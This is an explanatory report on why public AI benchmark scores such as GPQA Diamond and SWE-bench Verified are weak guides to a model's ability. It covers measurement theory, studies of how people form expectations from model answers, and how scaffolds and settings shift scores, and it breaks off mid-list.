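# Guessing how good an AI model is from public benchmark results, and why such guesses are often wrong

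## What is being guessed from a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. A developer's launch post for a new model usually gives a single number, the headline score, for each of several benchmarks. Leaderboards and news stories repeat these numbers, and people who never test the model themselves use them to judge how good it is and what it could do for them.

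A benchmark score records how one model did on one set of tasks under one set of conditions. Readers nearly always want to know something else, so they have to guess from the score. How much the score helps depends mostly on what they want to know.

### Where the percentage comes from

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice science test. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each, and tried to make them hard to look up. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field got 34% right after more than half an hour per question with full web access, while people with or working towards a PhD in the field got 65%. The "Diamond" part is the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. One of them gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which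 of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. (Short-lived states have blurred energies, and only one of the four gaps is wider than the blur.)

An evaluator sends the model each question as text, with an instruction to reason step by step and finish with a set phrase naming one letter. A program finds that phrase in the reply and compares the letter with the answer key. The score is the share of correct letters. Vals AI, a company that tests other firms' models, maintains a *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard on which the top score is 95.45%, or 189 of 198 questions. Each question is worth about half a percentage point.

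Blind guessing would score 25%, but the research group Epoch AI measured 13% to 15% for three older models, which often got no credit because they didn't give their answer in the required format. Even this very simple test partly measures how well a model follows formatting instructions, along with its science knowledge.

SWE-bench Verified is a programming test with 500 tasks, each based on a real bug report from one of twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and has to edit the code to fix it. In one task, a mathematics library crashes when it reads the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The evaluator then runs two sets of automatic checks that were hidden from the model. The first set failed before human programmers fixed the bug and passed afterwards, so it shows whether the model has fixed the bug too. The second set passed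 both before and after the human fix, so it shows whether the model broke anything else. The model solves a task only if every check passes. The test is called "Verified" because 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes. 68% of those tasks were removed based on their judgements, mostly for vague reports or unfair checks.

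A language model on its own only produces text. To open files and run commands, it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is the software around the model during a test, including prompts, tools, memory and retries. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* set-up, the scaffold is a loop in which the model takes one action, then receives the result and a reminder of how much text it may still read and write. Epoch cuts off the network and deletes the project's later history so that the model can't look up the human fix. A coding score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, GPT 5.5 scores 82.6% in a minimal scaffold and 76.4% in Codex, its developer's own coding tool.

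Both tests were hard when they came out. GPT-4 got 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test was released, and GPT-6 Astra now gets 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* results. The best score on the Vals AI leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified is 97.0%. Both benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the maximum that the tests no longer separate them. Vals AI has stopped running either one on new models, and Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

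### Four guesses from one number

Suppose a launch post gives a new model 93% on GPQA Diamond. A reader might use that number to guess:

1. what the model would score if someone else ran the same test;
2. whether it is better than a rival that scored 90%;
3. how it will do on a different test, such as SWE-bench Verified;
4. how it will do on the reader's own tasks.

People slide from one of these to another without noticing, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

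A published benchmark score is usually a decent guide to what someone else would get by rerunning the test. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond score with its own runs. For GPT-5, the developer reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. This is evidence against gross exaggeration, but Epoch's scores had standard errors (the typical size of chance variation) of 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could have missed an unfair gain of three or four points. Some other scores differ much more. For an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the developer reported 65% and Epoch measured 55%, which Epoch attributes to different settings. GPT-5.1 scored 86.6% on the Vals AI leaderboard but 65.2% in the *GPQA* report from Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of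 tests. Neither evaluator explains the difference. The lower score came from a run that took about two minutes, compared with 70 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro, so GPT-5.1 may have done very little reasoning before it answered.

It can be easier to predict which of two models is better than to predict either model's score, at least when the gap is wide. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reviews the history of ImageNet, a test of image recognition. When researchers rebuilt the test with new pictures collected in the same way, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. The order is less reliable when scores are close. In a contest to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, redrawing the test data changed the winner for school grades more than half the time. First and third place on the Vals AI list for GPQA Diamond are one and a half questions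 apart, which is too small a gap to show which model is better.

Which model is better also depends on the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads that same list with 95.45%, two points ahead of Claude Opus 5. On SWE-bench Verified, with both models in the same scaffold, Claude Opus 5 scores 97.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 78.8%. Anyone who had guessed the coding result from the science result would have picked the wrong model and missed the gap by about twenty points. This is one pair, chosen because it is striking. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that, across many models and tests, scores tend to rise and fall together. Epoch does not know why. Models may have some general ability that affects all the scores, or developers may work on every area separately before each release. The distinction matters for guessing because, if developers are improving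 the areas that have tests, an area without one may lag behind.

Most people care about how well a model performs on their own tasks, which is the furthest removed from what the score measures. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that 87% of the benchmark's tasks are bug fixes, that annotators expected about nine in ten to take an experienced engineer under an hour, and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. The reports are clear and the code is public, unlike the work of a programmer who spends the day on vague requests about a private codebase. The scoring differs too, since code can pass automatic checks without satisfying the people who have to maintain it.

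### The steps in between

A reader who uses a published score to predict how a model will do on other work usually infers first that repeating the test would give about the same score, then that the repeatable score reflects a skill, and finally that the model will show this skill elsewhere. Each inference needs its own assumptions.

Predicting the score of a repeat on the same questions mainly assumes that the second evaluator uses much the same prompt, settings and scaffold. If the repeat uses new questions of the same kind, the prediction also depends on three conditions listed by Freiesleben and Zezulka: the test questions did not influence the model, they are a random sample of the kind of question they represent, and there are enough of them. The first condition is often doubtful for public tests, because developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the questions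 and answers.

Inferring a skill from a score requires tasks that capture what the skill involves and cover its range, and a scoring rule that rewards it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of poor coverage. Some benchmarks reuse problems from an American school mathematics contest that bans calculators, so the problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score on them is little evidence of skill with large numbers, where language models struggle. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) makes the more general point that a set of right answers fits many descriptions of what a model can do. For example, "reasons well about science" and "picks the right one of four offered answers to an exam-style question" predict the same results on all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, and their predictions differ only when someone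 asks for help designing an experiment. More questions of the same type would not show which description is right.

The last step assumes that the skill carries over to a different task, tools and surroundings. Reynolds points out that sound evidence for each step need not make the whole chain sound. Suppose a benchmark shows that a bare model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and a law firm separately shows that memos from a search-equipped product are good after lawyers have reviewed them. The findings may both be right, but the benchmark adds no support to the firm's conclusion, because the two studies measured different things under the same name, "legal work". This example is hypothetical, so it shows how a chain can fail but not how often. In a real failure of this sort, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented statements)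 because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

### Reliability and validity

Two terms from educational testing help separate these steps. Reliability is how consistent a score is when someone repeats the test or another person runs it. Validity is how well a score measures the skill people take it to measure. Reliability matters mostly for the first step of the chain, and validity for the rest.

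A score can be reliable without measuring the skill the test is meant to measure. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports results on RACE, a test in which the model reads a passage and answers four-option questions about it. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.3%. With the passage removed, it still scored 67.4%, when guessing would have given about 25%. There is no reason to expect a very different score from a rerun without the passage, so 67.4% may well be reliable. But it doesn't measure how well the model understands a passage, because the model wasn't given one.

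It is less clear what the model was doing instead. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that even small models can learn to pick right answers on popular tests from the options alone, which suggests that wrong options often contain clues that they are wrong. But *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found models inferring the missing question and then answering it, which takes ability, though not the ability to read a passage. The ordinary 96.3% is still meaningful, since the passage clearly helped, but not all of it should be treated as reading comprehension.

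Benchmark builders do not always check that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence that their test did so, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### A score as an inference

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, never a direct measurement of it. The inference rests on a theory of what being capable means, which evaluators almost always leave unstated.

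The unstated theory is usually classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century. It treats a score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error averages zero and has nothing to do with ability. If that is right, averaging over many questions makes the errors cancel and leaves the true score. For people this is a tolerable assumption, since a tired student slips at random. Jo and Wilson argue that it fails for AI models, whose results shift in systematic ways with the wording of a question, the settings and the surrounding text. So for question *i* they write something closer to

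φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

where s is the effect of the wording xᵢ, r the effect of settings h, and g the effect of context c. These terms need not cancel. A benchmark normally has one wording per question, and the same small team wrote them all. If a model loses five points to that team's house style, it loses them on 200 questions and on 20,000, and nothing in the score separates the loss from a lack of ability.

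Other theories lead to different interpretations of the same answers. Item response theory, which underlies many modern school tests, estimates a model's ability from which questions it got right, so success on hard questions counts for more. Jo and Wilson tried four theories on seven small open models and eight language tasks. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task had easier questions. Two theories that break performance into separate skills led to different conclusions about social reasoning. Under one, poor answers indicated weak social reasoning, while under the other they could reflect a lack of world knowledge. However, classical test theory and item response theory ranked the models in mostly the same order. The choice of theory seems to matter more for claims about what a model can do than for ranking models.

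Jo and Wilson discuss two reasonable objections. The first is that engineers may need only a quick measure that moves in the right direction. Jo and Wilson accept this, but answer that using even a quick measure means assuming something about which variation is noise, and that people go on to quote the result for other purposes. The second objection is that a benchmark should predict real outcomes, whether or not anyone can name the skill behind it. This seems largely right for a reader who only wants to know whether a model will handle their work. A reader with a good record of how past scores related to that kind of work could do without a theory of capability. But few people have such a record, and those without one are relying on some theory, even if they haven't thought about it.

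### Putting a number on the guess

Because these are guesses, it helps to say how sure one is. A probability forecast gives the chance that a claim will prove true, such as a 70% chance that a model will score above 80% when Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified. For a quantity, a forecaster can give a 90% interval, which is a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the result. As an illustration, someone who sees a published score of 85% might give 80% to 89% for a rerun and 40% to 90% for the share of their own tasks that the model will do acceptably. The second range should be much wider because it has to cover doubt about every step from the published score to the model's performance on those tasks.

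Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and outcomes. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen, and about 90% of the forecaster's 90% intervals contain the result. Checking this takes many forecasts, and one miss proves very little. A calibrated forecast can also be useless. If someone repeatedly draws two models at random and asks whether the first will win, a person who always says "50%" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict which model will win.

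The error bars on Epoch AI's benchmark charts extend one standard error either side of the average, which covers roughly two thirds of the chance variation in results under Epoch's own settings. They don't account for uncertainty about whether the test measures the right skill or whether that skill carries over to other work.

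## How do people form expectations of a model from scores and examples?

People deciding whether to use a model have usually seen some scores, in a launch post or on a leaderboard, and a few examples of its answers. Companies often rely on rankings when they choose a model for a task, according to *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use leaderboards. But most experiments on how people form expectations have shown participants one or more of a model's answers and asked them to guess how it will do on something else. Far fewer have shown them anything like a score.

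### A chatbot with a false description

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people a chatbot and misled two thirds of them about which model it was. Each person read a page with a model's name, its release year and marks out of four for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to the marks of other models from the same developer. The reasoning and creativity marks came from the model's rank on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes on answers. The chatbot then ran on either that model or another from the same family, so someone who had read about GPT-5 might be using GPT-3.5, or the other way round. The researchers used three GPT models and three Claude models, and paired every model with every description from its family. As a result, 54 people were oversold, meaning they read about a better model than they got, 54 were undersold,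 and 54 got the model they had read about.

Participants rated how useful, easy to use, and intelligent they expected the chatbot to be. They rated it again after working with it on three tasks: recreating a target image, writing to an employer about a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

| Group | Usefulness and ease of use, before (1 to 5) | Intelligence, before (1 to 7) | Change after use |
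|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 | Down |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 | Slightly down |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 | Up |

People's estimates became more accurate as they used the models, and changed more when the description they had read was further off. The gap between the oversold and undersold groups narrowed, but after three tasks with the same models, the two groups still disagreed about how good the models were.

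The description made no detectable difference to the quality of the work. GPT-5 marked every submission, and the marks rose with the tier of the model participants actually used (p = 0.0006) but not with the tier described to them (p = 0.28). The description did change how people worked. On the initials task, participants whose model was oversold sent more and shorter messages and stayed closer to the model's wording, while those whose model was undersold treated the model more as a partner.

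Morabito and colleagues also found that people revised their ratings upwards if they felt the model had met or beaten their expectations, and if they had become more confident in working with it. A rise of one standard deviation in either went with a rise of 0.36 to 0.50 standard deviations in the ratings. The quality of the work barely predicted the change in ratings (−0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, neither distinguishable from zero).

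This last result is weaker than it looks. Human markers agreed only loosely about quality (a correlation of 0.30), and GPT-5's agreement with them was about as loose. A measure that noisy is unlikely to predict anything well. It is also not very surprising that people who say a model beat their expectations then rate it above their expectations.

The study was also small, and the researchers did not correct their p-values for the number of comparisons. They made six comparisons of the first ratings, covering three pairs of groups on two scales. The gap in rated intelligence between the oversold and undersold groups (p = 0.0009) would remain significant after a standard correction, while the gap in rated usefulness (p = 0.029) would not. Morabito and colleagues also write in their procedure that the first questionnaire came before the page about the model, although everywhere else they treat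 its answers as reactions to that page. If the page came second, it can't have caused the initial gap. But chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one in intelligence, so the order given in the procedure is probably a slip in the wording.

The ratings were also simplified to marks out of four, shown with a name and a date, and no participant saw a benchmark percentage. A participant who expected little from GPT-3.5 may have been reacting to its marks, its age or its reputation, and the study's design can't separate these influences.

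Still, the main finding matters for anyone who reads a launch post and then tries the model to check the claims, because their impression after an hour is influenced by what they read. Morabito and colleagues extend the point to leaderboards built from users' votes, though it should apply less where the site hides the models' names, unless voters recognise a model from its style.

### Easy failures and hard successes

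*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) studies what people conclude from a single AI answer. Its hypothesis is that people assume that what is hard or easy for humans is also hard or easy for AI, which the paper calls human projection.

It helps to start with how someone might judge a person. Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong pupils solve 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and weak pupils solve 80% and 20%. The teacher sees the pupil try one problem and updates by Bayes' rule:

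| What the teacher sees | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Success on an easy problem | 55% |
| Success on a hard problem | 75% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 33% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 5% |

Nearly everyone solves the easy problem, so failing it is much stronger evidence of ability, or the lack of it, than solving it. On the hard problem, success is more informative than failure. These numbers are invented, but Dreyfuss and Raux assume the same pattern, as does item response theory.

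The reasoning is sound as long as the teacher knows which problems are hard for the pupil. With an AI, people may not know. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that someone perceives a task *t* to have for an AI as

perceived difficulty(t) = λ × human difficulty(t) + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty(t)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At λ = 0 the person sees the AI's difficulties as they are. At λ = 1 the person judges the AI exactly as if it found the same things hard as people do, and a failure on a problem that any child could solve looks damning.

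To test this, they took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test, and measured how hard each one was by the share of adults who got it wrong. They also gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 and got 82% right. How hard a problem was for people had essentially no relation to whether ChatGPT got it wrong. It failed about a fifth of the problems that nearly everyone could do, and the same share of those that hardly anyone could.

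One group of participants then guessed the chance that a random person had solved each problem, and another group guessed the same for ChatGPT. Neither group knew about the other. For each rise of 10 percentage points in the share of people who failed a problem, the predicted chance of success fell by 6.7 points for a person (a slope of −0.67) and by 3.2 points for ChatGPT (a slope of −0.32). ChatGPT's actual success rate barely changed with the share of people who failed (a slope of about zero).

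The participants' average guess for ChatGPT was 80%, which was almost exactly its overall score. But they misjudged where it would fail, guessing around 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when it scored about the same on both. Someone can therefore have a good idea of a model's overall score and still use the model for the wrong things.

People may still project fully despite the gentler slope for ChatGPT. They thought machines were better at mathematics in general, and high expectations flatten the slope. Among those who guessed about people instead, the most optimistic tenth had a slope of −0.35, close to the one for ChatGPT.

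In the second half of the experiment, participants saw one answer, marked right or wrong, and revised their guess about a different, hard problem. As predicted, a hard success raised expectations more than an easy success, and an easy failure lowered them more than a hard failure. The estimates for ChatGPT imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised the guess by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest, while the difference between easy and hard failures was only about 5 points.

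### Handing tasks to an AI

Wrong expectations matter most when they change what people do. In Dreyfuss and Raux's second experiment, participants assigned mathematics problems to either a human or an AI. Humans succeeded 78% of the time on the easy problems and 23% on the hard ones, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. The best plan was therefore to give humans the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. People who project human difficulty onto the AI will tend to miss this plan, because they expect an AI that beats humans on hard problems to beat them on easy ones too.

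Participants made 60 practice choices and saw the result of each. They then made a final choice of who would solve 10 problems of each kind. For half of the participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and produced text as if someone were typing. For the others, it was a "black box" with no human features.

When the AI was presented as human-like, 34% of participants delegated everything to it, compared with 15% when it was presented as a black box. The share who found the best plan was 55% with the human-like presentation and 73% with the black box. Both groups had the same facts about the AI's performance, so the presentation must have changed how people interpreted them. The black-box version also made people less optimistic about the AI in general, but the difference between the groups remained when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for participants' initial expectations.

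These figures come from only 117 people, in the second of two runs. An earlier run with 309 people found the same drop in over-adoption but no rise in the share who chose the best plan. Many participants in that run seem to have misjudged how hard the problems were for people, so the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second run. Over-adopting also lost few right answers. Giving the AI all 20 problems would yield about 13.2 right answers on average, against 14.4 for the best plan.

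A third experiment used Dewey, a real chatbot on the parenting site ParentData.org that matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to some other question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers and then two useless ones. One group saw mix-ups that a person might make, and the other saw stranger ones. When a user asked for the best brand of car seat, for example, the more humanlike failure explained where in the car to install the seat, and the stranger one discussed brands of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of failure as equally useless.

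Trust fell by 75% more in the group that saw the stranger failures than in the group that saw the more human mistakes. At the end, 39% of the first group chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the second. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent roughly 6 and 15 people, so the finding about later use is fragile, but the finding about the link is fairly solid (p = 0.005). Most of Dewey's answers are useful, and Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a bizarre error is much weaker evidence of low quality in a chatbot that matches text than in a human adviser.

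### When a better model does worse

If people choose a model's tasks by what they think it can do, its results will depend on their beliefs as well as its skill. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines the consequences. It defines the human generalization function as a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly, after the person has seen its response to another.

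An ordinary benchmark score adds up the questions that the model gets right, each weighted by its share of the test:

benchmark score = Σ p(x) × t(x)

Here p(x) is the share of question x in the test, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. When people pick the questions, the weights change:

score on chosen tasks = Σ h(x | model) × t(x)

The share h(x | model) is how often people give this model question x. A user's mix of tasks can differ from a benchmark's, and here it also depends on the model.

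Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Both can do all arithmetic. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user tries both and correctly concludes that the weaker model is only good for arithmetic. Having seen the stronger one do advanced calculus, the user trusts it with all mathematics. With equal numbers of the three kinds of question, the results are:

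| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark covering all three kinds | 33% | 67% |
| Tasks the user gives it | Arithmetic only | All three kinds |
| Score on those tasks | 100% | 67% |

The stronger model correctly answers every question that the weaker one does, and more, but a larger share of its answers in use are wrong. With 100 questions of each kind, the weaker model gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while the stronger one gives 200 right and 100 wrong. The user is worse off with the stronger model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

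To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on pairs of questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Each participant guessed how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the guess. People didn't change their guesses for most random pairs, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and concentrated on those. BERT's predictions suggest that seeing a wrong answer changes people's minds more often than seeing a right one (46% against 32% of the time).

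Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to estimate what people would believe about eight real models, and compared those beliefs with the models' actual answers. For each question they calculated

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the estimated belief that it would be right, and α is the weight on its mistakes. They then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. A high value means that people would be confident where the model is right and doubtful where it is wrong. Setting α to 1 represents a user who relies on the model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong. Setting α to 99 represents one who needs to be 99% sure.

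With equal weights, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569, and the small model Alpaca 7B scored lowest, at 0.466. At the 99% setting, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks that people choose for them.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin, partly because nobody in the study chose any tasks. At the 99% setting, the result depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about questions the model gets wrong, and that confidence is roughly 60% for every model. GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by about one point, with no error bars. A small gap in this direction is expected, because GPT-4 gets more of the first questions right, which makes people slightly more confident about the second. The calculus example proves that a better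 model can do worse once people choose its tasks, but how often this happens is still unknown.

### Newer models and newer studies

Both papers tested models that are now several generations old, so their results can't be used to predict which tasks a 2026 model will fail. ChatGPT's flat record on school mathematics was measured on GPT-3.5 in August 2023. Another of Vafa and colleagues' examples is Llama-2 70B, which tracked football players swapping positions in one puzzle and then failed on an almost identical one.

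Newer evidence shows that AI still finds different things hard than people do, at least in places. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested newer models on tasks that economists use to make people work in experiments. The models averaged 100% on addition and 94% on decoding letters, which economists regard as mentally demanding, but struggled with the easier task of counting the zeros in an image. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model correctly defines a concept such as metaphor but can't reliably say which texts contain one, a task that would be easy for a person who could give the definition.

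The other question is whether people still project. The closest thing to a replication is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). In this preregistered experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

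People who had seen more errors bid less. But those who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, against 25 cents for those who had seen it fail on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The researchers had designed the experiment to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller one. Projection did appear in other results. Participants' stated expectations of AI worsened more after errors on simple diagrams (p = 0.036), and among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, five errors on simple diagrams lowered bids more than five on complex ones. That last result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

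This conflicts less with Dreyfuss and Raux than it first seems, because their participants saw one answer and these participants saw ten. Anyone who saw the tool fail on the simple diagrams also saw it succeed on the complex ones, and under projection the hard successes should partly offset the easy failures. In the simplest item response model the offset is complete, because two test-takers who get the same number right on the same ten tasks receive the same ability estimate, whichever tasks they failed. So a person could project fully and still bid the same amount in both groups. Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people don't mind odd errors if the pattern is easy to see. Their participants had a clear pattern and a summary of the results, and could learn when to avoid the tool.

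Other recent work suggests that people remain poor at predicting AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a finding by Carlini that people did only slightly better than chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 would get right. It also cites a finding that human predictions became less reliable as models improved. This may be because better models make fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to foresee.

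A model's failure on an easy question can lower people's expectations only if they recognise it as a failure. Dreyfuss and Raux told their participants whether each mathematics answer was right, but in everyday use people have to notice the mistakes themselves. Mitts (2025), in *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria*, surveyed 1,515 people about a model's answers to benchmark questions on short videos. Participants often took wrong answers to be right, and some who disagreed with the model doubted their own judgement or found reasons why the model might be correct.

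### Is projection a mistake?

Dreyfuss and Raux treat a belief as correct if it assigns the same chance of success to every problem, however hard the problem is for people. That was right for ChatGPT on these problems, but the participants had no way to know it. Without information about which problems are hard for an AI, the best guess depends on how a problem's difficulty for people usually relates to its difficulty for AI.

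How hard a task is for people and how hard it is for AI are usually somewhat related. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models across 19 combinations of task and language, and found that language models tended to do better on the tasks where people did better. The average correlation was 0.52, and for GPT-5 it was 0.47. This compares whole tasks, so it doesn't show that the same holds for individual questions. But it suggests that someone who knows only how hard a task is for people should expect an AI to do somewhat worse on the harder ones. In Dreyfuss and Raux's account of projection, a person has a vague impression of what the AI finds hard and fills the gap with what they know about people, relying more on that knowledge when the impression is vaguer. They don't consider this a simple bias, and it is a reasonable way to combine weak evidence with a prior.

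Projection is harder to defend once people have a record of the AI's own results. In the delegation experiment, a third of the people who met "Morgan" gave it everything after 60 rounds of feedback. This looks like projection, but some of them may have drawn a fair conclusion from a misleading sample. Suppose a participant gave 15 of the 30 easy practice problems to humans and 15 to the AI. With true success rates of 78% for humans and 66% for the AI, the AI would do at least as well as the humans about 30% of the time by luck alone.

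The human-like presentation produced more than twice as many of these choices as the black box, and luck can't explain the difference. A name and a typing effect are not evidence about which mathematics problems an AI can solve. So projection seems to be a sensible starting point that people rely on too heavily when an AI looks human. It is most likely to mislead them about tasks they have never seen the AI try.

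### From single answers to scores

The studies differ in how close they come to showing people a score:

| Study | What participants saw | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Morabito and colleagues | Marks based on a leaderboard, with the model's name and date, then their own use of it | Usefulness and intelligence |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, mathematics | One marked answer | Chance of solving another problem |
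| Dreyfuss and Raux, delegation | Results of 60 tasks, one at a time | Whether to use a human or the AI |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, parenting | Five answers | Trust, and whether to use the chatbot |
| Vafa and colleagues | One answer | Chance of answering another question |
| Anthis and colleagues | Ten attempts and a summary with the error rate | How much to pay to use the tool |
| Mitts | Individual answers to video questions | Whether the model was accurate and impressive |

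Apart from Morabito and colleagues' marks, the error rate in the diagram experiment is the closest thing to a headline score. It affected how much people bid for a chance to use the tool, but only slightly. If the tool kept the same error rate on new diagrams, that chance would be worth 45 cents to someone who had seen 10% errors and 25 cents to someone who had seen 50%. The average bids were 27 and 21 cents, a difference of 6 cents instead of 20. Some caution was reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted that they could match the ones in the examples. Even so, the bids suggest that people discount a good record much more than a bad one.

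Human projection may well affect how people interpret benchmark scores, although none of these experiments tested it. Developers like to report results on tests that people find very hard. A model that scores 93% on GPQA Diamond, which even experts find hard, seems to have solved many hard problems. A reader who projects will conclude that it can surely handle easier work, such as counting items in a picture or keeping a spreadsheet consistent. Failures that spread online tend to be on easy tasks, like ChatGPT miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry", and the same reader may take one of them as proof that the model is useless. The reader could therefore be too optimistic after a launch post and too pessimistic about the same model a week later.

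## How much does a score change with the way the test is run?

A model can get quite different scores on the same benchmark depending on the prompt, scaffold, number of attempts and other settings the tester chooses. On a multiple-choice test like GPQA Diamond, these choices usually change the score by a few points. On tests where the model carries out a long task, they often change it by ten points or more, and in one case from September 2026 they changed it by 37. Chance can raise or lower a score by a few more points.

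### Prompt and temperature

Every evaluator using GPQA Diamond gives the model the same questions and options, but the instructions around them vary. Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running the test and found that each worded the instructions differently. Two of the four include an instruction to think step by step. The programs also differ in temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At 0 the model should always choose the most likely word, and at higher values it chooses less likely ones more often. The default is 0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1 in the other.

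Epoch then tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with the same settings varied by about as much. So this experiment gives no good evidence that the prompt or the temperature made a difference. Epoch thinks prompts mattered more for older models.

Temperature can change scores on longer tasks a great deal, but the effect varies by model. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models on SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination of model, temperature and scaffold. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1, which its developers recommend, and 20.4% at 0, about a third fewer. Devstral-2's score barely changed, from 63.5% at its recommended 0.2 to 63.8% at 0.

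### Scaffold and tools

Epoch AI found that the scaffold, including the tools it provides, affects the score more than any other choice in setting up a test. Switching scaffolds changed the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The results of Bjarnason and colleagues include an even larger gap. They used two scaffolds: nano-agent, a minimal one of their own, and R2E-Gym, which has more features. At the recommended temperatures, two of the models scored:

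| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Devstral-2 solves twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview when both are run with nano-agent, but the two are level with R2E-Gym. The gap closes mainly because Devstral-2 does much worse with R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview also does slightly better there, possibly because its developers trained it in R2E-Gym.

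Giving every model the same scaffold can still favour one of them, which makes a fair comparison difficult. If each model gets its own scaffold, people may tune the scaffold to the test. Epoch advises using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much the best systems can do.

### Attempts and time to think

Most headline scores are meant to show how often a model succeeds on its first attempt. Some evaluators instead report the share of tasks that it solves at least once in several attempts, or the share that it solves every time. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues report:

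- 34.4% on a single attempt;
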